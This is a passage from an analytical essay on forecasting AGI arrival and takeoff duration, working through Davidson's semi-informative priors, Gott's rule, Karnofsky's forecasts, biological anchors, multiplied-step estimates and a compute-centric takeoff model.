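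Finally, the trial definition sets what counts as one attempt. A trial can be a calendar year, a fixed percentage increase in the total research done so far, or a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Under the last two definitions, faster growth means more trials per year.

### Deriving the 4%

With one virtual success the formula is simple. Write the first-trial probability as 1/N. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N+n). The chance that the first n trials all fail is therefore

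(N−1)/N × N/(N+1) × … × (N+n−2)/(N+n−1) = (N−1)/(N−1+n).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. The chance reaches one half when n = N−1, so the median wait is N−1 trials.

This also removes the problem with trial length. If N is 300 when trials last a year, the median wait is 299 years, or 3,588 months. A forecaster who prefers monthly trials can set N to 3,589, and the predictions for the end of each year stay the same.

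Davidson's best guess was N = 300 when each calendar year counts as one trial. The chance of no AGI in the 64 years to 2020 was then 299/363, and the chance of none in the 80 years to 2036 was 299/379. Given no AGI by 2020, the chance of none by 2036 was therefore 363/379, or 95.8%, which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the report, mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%, when it is about a third of 1%.

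Past failure lowers the estimate only slightly. If AI research had begun in 2021, the same N would have given a 5.1% chance of success in its first sixteen years. Sixty-four years without AGI reduced that to 4.2%. Davidson concluded that past failure is a good reason to doubt very confident forecasts of early AGI, but not a reason to go far below 5%. Within this framework, a forecaster whose estimate is far below 5% must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take many centuries.

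### Where one in 300 came from

Davidson chose the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with four reference classes, which are groups of cases that resemble it in some way.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
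| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Research fields have a good record of reaching ambitious goals. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, the summary of his full report, Davidson points out that physicists did not know of the strong nuclear force in 1930, yet there was an atomic bomb by 1945 and a nuclear power plant by 1951. The full report lists eleven achievements with a median completion time of 75 years. Such lists leave out failures, and the cautious estimate of 1/300, which gives a 25% chance of AGI in the first century of research, is partly meant to correct for this omission.

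Transformative technologies are much rarer. Davidson counted two, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and assumed that another is more likely in years when technology in general advances faster. AGI cannot be more likely than a transformative technology of any kind, so this class sets an upper limit on the probability of AGI. The technologies that people were pursuing in 2020 provide a check on the method, because giving every such project a high chance of success would imply far more revolutionary inventions than anyone expects. Mathematical conjectures had the best data of the four classes, but Davidson doubted that building AGI is much like proving a theorem.

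He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He called all the arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

Faster growth in research raised the forecast. Davidson took 4.3% a year as typical growth for a research field, while the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11%. Counting trials by research effort instead of calendar years raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%, and counting them by computing power raised it to 15%. He combined the three versions, giving each an initial weight of 30% and leaving 10% for AGI being impossible. He reduced the weight of any version that had strongly implied AGI before 2020. His central estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

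These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Epoch AI reads them as implying a 10% chance of AGI by about 2044 and a median date after 2100. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI* summarises a later review of forecasting models in which Epoch AI compared the method with Cotra's "biological anchors", a more detailed model of the computing power needed to train transformative AI. Cotra's model had a median of 2052. Karnofsky also drew on the 2021 report for his own forecast.

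Davidson's figures estimate what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only about the resources going into AI research and whether AGI existed yet. He did not mean them to be a complete forecast. In 2021 he thought that ignoring the state of the technology made his near-term probabilities too high, because AI was still so far from AGI. The omission now has the opposite effect. The person in isolation would count 2021 to 2025 as five more years of failure, which by Davidson's calculation lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Anyone who watched AI advance during those years would be more likely to raise it.

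### Extending the method to the length of takeoff

Davidson did not apply this framework to takeoff duration, so the following calculations are an extension of his method and not his results. Start the clock when takeoff starts, and count the end of takeoff as success. Each short stretch of time in which takeoff doesn't end is a failed trial. If the median duration is m years, the formula for one virtual success becomes

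chance that takeoff lasts longer than t years = m/(m+t).

The estimate no longer depends on the length of a trial, and the forecaster only has to choose the median. If the median is three years, the chance that takeoff lasts longer than t years is 3/(3+t). This gives a 25% chance that takeoff ends within a year, a 10th percentile of four months and a 90th percentile of 27 years.

These numbers are close to the personal percentiles of 0.3, 3 and 20 years that Davidson reached separately in 2023. The calculation assumes his median, so only the spreads can be usefully compared. With one virtual success, the 10th percentile is always a ninth of the median and the 90th is always nine times the median, so the 90th is 81 times the 10th. In Davidson's percentiles the ratio is 67. The similar spreads give some support for being very uncertain about the duration, but they don't support a median of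 three years.

The upper tail is also sensitive to the number of virtual successes. Davidson found half a virtual success plausible but less reasonable than one. If the forecaster uses half and keeps the three-year median, the chance that takeoff lasts longer than t years becomes 1/√(1+t), and the 90th percentile rises from 27 years to 99. The same change lowered Davidson's calendar-year estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 3.6%.

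The mean duration is infinite with either setting, because very long takeoffs don't become unlikely fast enough. If a forecaster counts every takeoff longer than 100 years as lasting exactly 100, the mean with one virtual success is about 11 years. With a cap of 1,000 years, the mean is about 17, and each further tenfold increase in the cap adds about seven years. So a planner who multiplies a yearly cost by the mean length of takeoff will get an answer that depends mostly on an arbitrary cap. The median and other percentiles don't have this problem.

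### Revising the estimate from elapsed time

Forecasters can also use the formula to revise the estimate during takeoff. If t years have passed without completion, the chance that takeoff lasts at least r more years is (3+t)/(3+t+r). The median remaining time is therefore 3+t years, which is three years at the start and nine years once six have passed. The estimate grows because each year without completion is evidence that takeoff is slow.

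The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a similar rule in 1993 that uses only elapsed time. A random moment in a thing's existence is equally likely to fall in the first half or the second, so the median remaining time equals the time elapsed. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and estimated a 50% chance that it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

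Under Gott's rule, something that has lasted t years has a t/(t+r) chance of lasting at least r more years. This is the takeoff formula without the 3. The two formulas give very different results when t is small, but the difference shrinks as t grows.

| Time since takeoff began | Median time remaining, three-year prior | Median time remaining, Gott | Chance of ending within a year, three-year prior | Chance of ending within a year, Gott |
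|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 years 1 month | 1 month | 24% | 92% |
| 1 year | 4 years | 1 year | 20% | 50% |
| 10 years | 13 years | 10 years | 7% | 9% |

Davidson's example of a new building shows the problem with relying on elapsed time alone. Buildings usually last for many years, so we shouldn't expect one that has stood for a month to last only about another month. Elapsed time is a good guide only when something has already lasted much longer than people had reason to expect. This is why the two rules in the table nearly agree after ten years.

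Gott's argument also requires the observer to arrive at a random moment, but people watching for takeoff will ask how long it will last as soon as they think it has begun. Before it begins, the elapsed time is zero, and Gott's rule gives no usable forecast.

### Before takeoff, only the reference class matters

A related problem with the three-year prior is that there are no failed trials to learn from before takeoff starts. When Davidson forecast AGI, he had 64 failed years to use, though they changed his estimate only slightly. A forecaster who enters a median of three years gets the same median back, and the formula adds only the spread around it. The forecast can therefore be no better than the reference class that suggested the median.

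Several historical cases could be used to set the starting estimate. The table takes a single duration from each as the median, which is crude but shows how much the estimate depends on the case chosen.

| Source of the median | Median | Chance of takeoff in under 1 year | Chance of takeoff lasting over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's personal estimate | 3 years | 25% | 23% |
| Nuclear physics, from not knowing of the strong force to the atomic bomb (1930 to 1945) | 15 years | 6% | 60% |
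| Chess programs, from the first tournament win against a human to beating the world champion (1967 to 1997) | 30 years | 3% | 75% |
| Davidson's eleven research achievements | 75 years | 1% | 88% |
| Britain's Industrial Revolution (about 1760 to 1850) | 90 years | 1% | 90% |

None of these historical cases suggests a median near three years, and they are analogies for different things. Chess is the closest match for a capabilities takeoff because machines crossed the range of human ability, but they did so in only one game. The Industrial Revolution is a better match for an impact takeoff, but its dates are disputed. The research achievements mostly began when people knew little about the problem, so they resemble the whole history of AI more than its final stage.

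People who expect a fast takeoff can object to the whole list because humans did the research in every case, and AI might do research far faster. People who expect a slow takeoff can reply that experiments, factories and regulation would still take time. Both arguments may be sound, but they are about how AI development works, which a semi-informative prior is supposed to leave out. A forecaster who uses them to choose three years over thirty is already building a model.

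Davidson's academic reviewers were Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, Robin Hanson, and Joe Halpern. Their reviews led to suggestions for more reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, hard business problems, and the time between conceiving a technology and realising it, as with computers from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing. These all concern how long people wait for something to exist, so they help little in estimating how long takeoff lasts once it has begun.

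Hanson begins his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by saying that an ideal mathematical paper states all its assumptions in the introduction, so that a trusting reader can skip the rest, while in other papers readers have to search for them. A forecast of takeoff duration can easily meet the higher standard, because the forecaster needs to state only the median and its source, the number of virtual successes, and the two end points.

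### The objection to a "first trial"

One reader makes a more basic criticism in a comment on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's guide, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*. The reader argues that there is no clear-cut first trial for AGI, that nobody could give it a sensible probability, and that such a probability would have no bearing on later trials, and concludes that the prior is "useless".

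Davidson had already answered part of this in Appendix 12 of his report, reproduced in Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. He concedes that AI research is not a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success. But a forecaster can drop the trials and treat the formula as a direct statement of how much total effort AGI might need. The first-trial probability then only sets where the curve starts. The takeoff formula already has this form, since it uses only a median and a length of time. This answers the complaint about meaning but does not help anyone choose the number, and Davidson admits that without the trials there is no particular reason to prefer this family of curves.

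He defends the curve by arguing that other reasonable curves would probably change the chance of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two. He tested a version in which AGI requires several independent breakthroughs, which makes success in the earliest years very unlikely. When he kept the chance of AGI in the first century at about 25%, the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two breakthroughs and to 6.9% with a hundred. The results are similar because several decades had already passed, and the forecaster can't rule out that only one breakthrough remains.

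That defence fails for takeoff because the earliest months matter most. Suppose takeoff ends only when two independent tasks are complete, each following the same kind of curve, and the overall median is still three years. The chance that takeoff ends within four months is then about 4.5%, down from 10% under the simple formula. With ten tasks, it is 0.7%. The three curves have the same median and similar 90th percentiles, between 20 and 27 years, but their chances of such a fast takeoff differ more than tenfold. An analyst who cares mainly about that chance should not use the simple formula to estimate it.

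Davidson also says that the framework is not very useful when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. That may become possible during takeoff. If the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate rose from 20% to 80% in the first year, the formula would raise the median remaining time from three years to four. That estimate would be reasonable only if there were reason to think the last fifth of the tasks was much harder than the rest.

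## Forecasting from underlying trends, as Karnofsky does

A semi-informative prior leaves out what people know about the state of AI. Karnofsky, who was co-head of Open Philanthropy when it published Davidson's 2021 report, wanted to use that knowledge. He forecast the date of transformative AI, not the length of takeoff, but his method can be extended to it.

In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He called that view moderately robust, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. Trends gave him little help, since affordable computers had perhaps already matched the brain's processing power, but he could infer little from that about what AI could do. He relied mainly on long discussions with three friends who were junior researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and he warned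 that they were not a representative sample.

In 2021 Karnofsky estimated the chance of developing PASTA, his name for AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He gave more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. His 2016 forecast had the same 10% minimum and 2036 deadline. If a constant yearly chance adds up to 10% over 20 years, only 7.6% is left for the last 15, so by keeping the 10% minimum he gave each remaining year a slightly higher chance than before.

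Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. He has a large financial stake in the company because his wife co-founded it and has served as its president, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded that July. In the interview, he described humanity as "potentially about to introduce the second advanced species ever". That suggests a date well before 2060, but it is not a probability, so it cannot be compared with the ones he gave earlier.

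### Underlying quantities and thresholds

Karnofsky's *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* gives three reasons why this kind of forecast differs from predicting an election or the weather. It looks decades ahead instead of days or months. It lacks rich data and a record of similar past forecasts, whereas an election model can use hundreds of polls and the record of how accurate earlier polls were. It also describes an unfamiliar future. A forecaster can extend the yearly rise in world population to ten billion, but no published series measures how transformative AI has become.

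Karnofsky looks for an underlying quantity that changes regularly, then argues that something new happens once it passes a certain level. Water at 150°F shows no sign of bubbling, but someone who has watched it warm from 70°F and knows that water boils at 212°F can predict that it will bubble. In January 2020 there were few COVID-19 cases and no sense of emergency, yet some people extrapolated from the exponential growth in cases and predicted overflowing hospitals. Climate scientists likewise start from greenhouse gas emissions, because they would predict a much milder future if they extrapolated from recent temperatures alone.

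Progress in AI is hard to forecast by tracking how impressive the systems are, because AI doesn't develop in the order that children do. Programs beat the best humans at chess long before they could reliably tell a dog from a cat. Karnofsky thought it would be convenient if AI passed a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on up to Nobel-level work, at a steady pace over decades. If it instead matched insects, then mice, then monkeys on their hardest tasks, it might show no scientific ability until very near the end. He also doubted that experts would ever agree on a scale, because he had seen one AI researcher call a result huge while another called it minor.

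This part of his case has weakened. He suggested that AI might master tasks that take a human one second, then tasks that take ten seconds, and he expected this progression to be confusing. Forecasters now measure something similar, the time horizon of the coding tasks AI can complete, though they still don't know what time horizon would matter.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Many people's first reaction to a forecast of transformative AI this century is that it is too wild to accept without extraordinary evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky says he had the same reaction and tried to quantify it. Similarly, when a founder says their start-up will be the next Google, a listener thinks of the huge number of start-ups that weren't and gives the claim a low starting probability, which the founder has to overcome with evidence.

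He applied this to his own claim that the current century had a 15% to 30% chance of being the most important in history. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

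He replied that the centuries are not alike. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and has already explored the solar system, so he found it reasonable to expect a stable galaxy-wide civilisation to begin within the next thousand centuries. That raises the chance for a given century to about 1 in 1,000, which he admitted was still about a hundred times too low for his claim. To close the remaining gap, he pointed out that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that serious work on AI began within living memory.

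To forecast the date of transformative AI, he started from Davidson's semi-informative priors, which gave 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. He described his own figures as not much higher, which is fair only for 2036. Moving from 13% to his 50% by 2060 takes evidence that is nearly seven times as likely if transformative AI is coming by then as if it isn't. Moving from 20% to his two thirds by 2100 takes evidence that is eight times as likely. Evidence of that strength isn't extraordinary, but it has to come from AI itself, because general remarks about an unusual century are too weak.

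Karnofsky took more seriously the sceptical objection that economic growth was not speeding up, as it already should be if AI were about to transform the economy. He answered that growth has mostly accelerated over the long run of history, and that one extrapolation of the whole record gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. But he said the objection made him doubt forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier.

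### Biological anchors as bounds

Karnofsky found Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report the most informative evidence about AI. The report estimates when some project will be able to afford the computation needed to train transformative AI. Cotra estimated how much computation that would take from several biological comparisons, such as a model the size of a human brain learning tasks of various lengths. The amount a project can afford rises as spending grows, chips get cheaper and algorithms become more efficient. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

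In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky (2021) accepted most of the criticisms he had heard of the biological anchors model. The model treats AI as the product of one enormous training run, which he thought was almost certainly wrong. It treats computing power as the only major obstacle, though suitable training data might be harder to get. It also leaves out breakthroughs that would make the computation unnecessary. Climate models are designed to include every major influence on temperature so that they can produce a best guess, but the biological anchors model omits known influences on AI timelines.

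He therefore used it to decide which probabilities would be hard to defend.

| Transformative AI by | His probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

The report projects that by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks where a single attempt takes a vast amount of computation. They would also have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if they had still not succeeded. On most subjects he translates mild surprise into 60% to 65%, but here he lowered it to 50% because of the burden of proof. So the 50% is a judgement informed by the model, and it cannot be derived from the model's equations.

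Karnofsky's 50% ceiling for 2036 has held up least well. He set it because every argument for such an early date seemed to need several uncertain things to go right. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, argued the opposite in a comment. He said that for AI not to pass a point of no return by 2036, several routes would all have to fail, including generalising from easier tasks, splitting hard tasks into easy ones, and finding a new method. Karnofsky answered that there were several routes in 1970 and 1990 too. Kokotajlo replied that fifteen years before their exchange, the only route had been to hope for an unprecedented breakthrough.

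### The threshold and the trend

Water is an easy case because people have boiled it before. Nobody has seen computation reach the threshold for transformative AI, so the level in Cotra's model is a careful guess. Yudkowsky argued that her parameters might not even describe the kind of system that first reaches AGI. He also suspected that the design of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, would not improve far beyond its existing level. Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the threshold is a soft upper limit, because once one expensive route becomes affordable, somebody will probably succeed by that route or a cheaper one. This argument assumes that the expensive route would work, and Karnofsky thought something close to the GPT design was a strong contender for a route that would.

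Events so far support him on that point. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from early 2026, finds that AI improved after 2020 mainly through more computation, as Cotra expected. The largest mistake was in the growth rate of effective compute, which Cotra and Davidson put at about 3.6-fold a year and Epoch AI later measured at 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithmic efficiency, which tripled each year instead of rising by 30%. Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest gains. She had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other. With the measured rates, Davidson's model gives AGI in about 2030.

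This is a problem for the method, because the trend was supposed to be the reliable part. The retrospective does not confirm the threshold either. Its argument that the threshold is plausible rests partly on how far AI still seems to have to go, which is the sort of impression Karnofsky distrusted.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a rejoinder on LessWrong, argues that if five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the result is usually within a factor of five. But if one input has no connection with reality, neither does the result, and averaging several such guesses only hides the problem. One of Cotra's anchors was the computation done by all animals during evolution, over 90% of which turned out to come from nematode worms. Astral Codex Ten replies that removing every anchor except the most plausible one barely changes the forecast. This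 defends the forecast but not the procedure that produced it. Still, an unreliable estimate of the threshold is no reason to expect AI to arrive late, since the true threshold could be lower.

### One funder and no field of experts

Karnofsky presented his forecast as the combined result of several reports that approached the question from different angles, and disclosed that most of them came from Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2025) recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the organisation set up the team behind this work to investigate the beliefs that drove its own priorities, and that an early summary of the hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Even a team that tests such hypotheses honestly can share assumptions that outsiders would have questioned.

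Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, replies that outside specialists reviewed the main reports: machine learning researchers for biological anchors, economists for the work on explosive growth, and academics who study probability for the semi-informative priors. He thinks none of their disagreements showed that a report contradicted a clear consensus. Such review can catch errors within a report, but it doesn't make two reports independent. Davidson's 2023 model built on Cotra's, and both greatly underestimated how fast algorithms improve, so their agreement on that input provided little more evidence than a single estimate.

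Karnofsky acknowledged that no expert consensus supported his figures. The subject has no established field, and he thought relying only on AI researchers would be like asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. He gave three reasons for acting anyway: a field might not mature in time, publishing a definite claim is the best way to attract someone who can refute it, and people who always wait for consensus will never recognise anything important early. These are good reasons to take the forecast seriously, but they are not evidence that 50% by 2060 is more accurate than 25%.

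### Multiplying the steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use a very different calculation and get odds far below Karnofsky's. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, they list ten things that must all happen by 2043 and estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
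| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% |

The product is 0.4%, the same as if each of the ten steps had a chance of about 58%. That average would have to be 79% for the product to reach even 10%, and 93% for it to reach 50%.

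The two forecasters concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. They say this could be misleading if they had missed parallel routes, or if they had estimated each step's probability without assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded. They deny making either mistake, because their steps are meant to be general enough to cover any route and they did adjust for earlier success. For instance, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster and would also be more likely to go to war.

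The number of steps matters less than how they combine. If five independent steps are all necessary and each has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all succeed is 33%. If there are five independent routes, each with a 20% chance, and any one is enough, the chance of success is 67%. Kokotajlo's argument has the second form. Which form is right depends on whether a failed step stops progress or researchers can work around it.

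But most of the gap between 0.4% and Karnofsky's figures comes from a difference in definition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require AI that already does nearly all valuable work, on a large scale and at a cost comparable to human labor. Expensive superhuman AI would not count. Without the steps on running costs, robots and mass production, the probabilities of the other seven multiply to 9%. The comparison is rough because AI that automates science also has to be affordable, and the chances of the remaining steps might change. Still, to someone forecasting takeoff, those three steps seem to describe what happens during it more than what has to happen before it starts, so a low chance of completing them by 2043 is partly a forecast that takeoff will be slow.

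### From one threshold to two

Karnofsky's probabilities don't show how long takeoff will last, because they concern a single threshold. He said that if transformative AI arrives, there is at least a 50% chance that humans will "soon afterward" no longer be the main force in world events, but he didn't say how soon. Using his method to forecast takeoff's duration would require a threshold for its start, another for its end, and the speed at which the underlying quantity moves between them.

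Suppose the quantity is effective compute, and measure it in orders of magnitude above today's level. If the starting threshold is at A, the final one at B, and effective compute grows by r orders of magnitude a year, then takeoff starts in A/r years, ends in B/r years and lasts

(B − A)/r years.

Take invented thresholds of 6 and 10, with tenfold growth a year, so that r = 1.

| Case | Start (years from now) | End (years from now) | Duration (years) |
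|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Both thresholds 3 higher | 9 | 13 | 4 |
| First threshold 1 higher, second 1 lower | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Original thresholds, 3.6-fold growth a year | 10.8 | 18 | 7.2 |

In the second case, the forecaster gets both dates wrong by three years but the duration exactly right. In the third, both dates are wrong by only one year, but the true duration is half the forecast. The duration forecast is wrong only when the errors in the two dates differ in size or direction.

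How much of the error cancels when one threshold is subtracted from the other depends on why the forecaster was wrong. Misjudging how efficiently machines learn compared with brains will probably shift both thresholds in the same direction, while overlooking a skill that only the last few tasks require will shift only the second. If the error in each threshold has a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude and the two errors are unrelated, the standard deviation of the gap is 4.2, which is more than the gap of 4 in this example. If the correlation between the errors is 0.9, it falls to 1.3. Evidence about how the two thresholds are related can therefore improve the forecast more than better evidence about either one.

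The speed during takeoff matters just as much. For a fixed gap, Cotra's and Davidson's rate would give a duration almost twice as long as the measured rate does. Even a rate measured correctly today may not hold once AI does much of the research, or once chips and electricity run short.

Bounds on the start and end dates also cannot replace an estimate of the duration. A forecaster who is sure that takeoff will start no earlier than 2027 and end no later than 2060 can conclude that it will last at most 33 years, but those limits allow a takeoff of one month just as well.

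## Calculating the duration from compute

The duration of takeoff is roughly the gap between two capability thresholds divided by the average speed of crossing it. Davidson's 2023 report uses AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them as the thresholds, and measures the gap by the effective compute needed to train each. His best guess for the gap is 4 orders of magnitude, and the median duration in his simulations is about three years.

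Effective compute treats better algorithms as if they were extra computation. If 2025 algorithms need a tenth of the computation that 2020 algorithms needed for the same result, each operation in 2025 counts as ten. Davidson assumes that AGI could have been trained with the ideas of 2020, given enough computation and two to five years for experts to experiment and design the training run. His median estimate of the computation needed is 10^36 operations, while the largest run he cites used about 3 × 10^24. Because the model treats new algorithms only as a way to reduce the computation needed, it covers AGI that comes from improving and enlarging existing kinds of AI, but not from entirely new approaches.

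### The size of the gap

Nobody had trained either kind of AI when Davidson wrote, so he estimated the effective compute gap from indirect evidence.

The gap can't be wider than the distance from existing AI to AGI. With Davidson's median requirement, that distance was about 11.5 orders of magnitude (his summary gives 7.5, apparently by mistake). He also thought that AI trained with 10^27 effective operations, about 300 times as many as the largest training run had used, would still perform fewer than 20% of tasks. That lowers the maximum gap to 9 orders of magnitude.

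Comparisons of language models suggested a gap of about 5 orders of magnitude. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much computation as GPT-2. After comparing what the two could do, Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or a 90,000-fold increase in computation. Trends in test scores also implied that language models would master some benchmarks with 4 orders of magnitude less computation than others. Jobs differ from one another more than benchmarks do, so he expected the gap for the whole economy to be wider than the gap between benchmarks.

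Comparisons between brains suggested a much smaller gap. Among humans, a 10% bigger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points. Davidson extrapolates "heroically" to a brain ten times as big, which would gain about 120 points, and he thinks that would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as big might need 100 times as much training computation, because it also needs more data, so the gap would be about 2 orders of magnitude. A comparison with chimpanzees gives a gap of only about 1 order of magnitude. In a separate post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson notes that human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a threefold increase in model size takes about ten times as much training computation.

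The difficulty of automating part of a job is another reason to expect a small gap. The tasks in a job depend on one another, and companies usually take decades to reorganise work around a machine that can do only some of them. They would not have time to do this in a takeoff of a few years, so AI might have to be nearly good enough to do whole jobs before it could readily take over even a fifth of the tasks.

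The gap would be wide if the hardest tasks required a kind of training that used much more compute. If a model could learn the first 20% of tasks from ten-second attempts but needed month-long attempts to learn the rest, the gap would exceed 5 orders of magnitude, because a month is about 260,000 times as long as ten seconds.

Davidson settled on a gap of 4, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. He thought a gap below 2 fitted badly with how slowly AI improved with more training, and a gap far above 5 fitted badly with how quickly intelligence rises with brain size.

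The comparisons with brains are weaker than they look, because they treat ability as a single scale. AI can memorise huge amounts, never sleeps, and learns best where data are plentiful or answers are easy to check. Those strengths might let it do 20% of tasks long before it can do the rest. Davidson points out that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most of them farmed, using methods that came nowhere near automating all of those tasks. This is a good reason to expect a wide gap, but it doesn't show how wide the gap is.

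### The speed of crossing it

The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × operations per dollar × dollars spent.

The factors that make up effective compute multiply together, so their growth rates add. Davidson forecasts the growth of algorithms and hardware with a semi-endogenous growth model. "Endogenous" means that technology improves because people do research on it, rather than at a fixed rate the forecaster supplies. "Semi" means that improvements get harder to find, so steady progress takes ever more research.

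Historically, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research came with about five doublings of operations per dollar. Each doubling of cumulative spending on software research came with about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, so if that spending grows by 25% a year, efficiency grows by about 31%. Hardware responds more slowly to a surge in spending, because a few years of higher budgets add little to the total from earlier decades. If growth in yearly hardware research spending rose from 5% to 17%, growth in the cumulative total would take about eight years to reach 10%.

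Davidson expected spending to surge once investors "wake up" to AI's potential, which he assumed would happen when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. He based the size of the surge on past growth in the chip industry, wartime munitions production, and American defence and space research after the Second World War.

| What grows | Forecast after investors wake up | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
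| Efficiency of algorithms | Doubles every 2.2 years | 0.14 |
| Operations per dollar | Doubles every 3 years, then faster | 0.10 at first |
| World spending on computation | Doubles every 3 years | 0.10 |
| Share of the world's chips in the largest run | Grows quickly until it reaches a limit | About 0.3, then 0 |

The total starts at about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. It falls to about 0.4 when developers can no longer give the largest run a bigger share of the world's chips. (Davidson describes that share as tripling every year, but his growth rate of 72% is closer to doubling, and it fits the total better.)

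Suppose the gap is 4 and the growing share of chips covers 1 of it. The other 3, at 0.4 a year, take about eight years, so the average speed is 0.5 a year. If the gap were only 2, the growing share of chips would cover half of it, and the crossing would take two to three years. A smaller gap therefore shortens takeoff in two ways: there is less to cross, and developers cross a larger fraction of it at the higher speed.

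### What AI adds to its own progress

That calculation leaves out any help from AI. Davidson adds it with a standard economic model of task substitution. In this model, output depends on many tasks, and extra work on one task only partly makes up for a shortage on another. For example, a hospital with unlimited diagnoses but few surgeons could treat more patients, but not an unlimited number.

If L is the amount of labour on each task, total output is

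Y = (average of L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ sets how easily one task can substitute for another. When ρ is negative, scarce tasks limit total output, and more negative values make this bottleneck tighter. Davidson's best guess is −0.5.

Output is 1 when each task gets one unit of labour. If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, the human workers move to the remaining tasks, which then get 1/(1−x) units each. The gain is smallest when AI does just as much on each of its own tasks, so that every task has 1/(1−x) units and output is also 1/(1−x).

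The largest gain comes if AI supplies unlimited labour for its tasks. A huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero, so those tasks contribute nothing to the average, and output is

Y = [(1−x) × (1/(1−x))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = 1/(1−x)^(1−1/ρ).

With ρ at −0.5, the exponent is 3, so the gain lies between 1/(1−x) and its cube.

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest increase in output | Largest increase in output |
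|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 1.95-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 64-fold |

The formula has no upper limit as x approaches 100%, so the full model also includes tasks that only machines and equipment can do. Unlimited AGI with no extra equipment raises world output about sixfold in Davidson's summary and about fourfold in his full report. The same increase in cognitive labour speeds up hardware research about a hundredfold. He calls his estimate of these bottlenecks a "wild guess". In software research, the scarce equipment is computing power for experiments.

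The same arithmetic applies to research, using the amount of research done each year instead of output. Doubling the research less than doubles progress because researchers duplicate one another's work. Davidson guesses that when AI can automate 20% of tasks in the economy, it will have automated 20% to 40% of tasks in AI research, and that this will make progress 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast.

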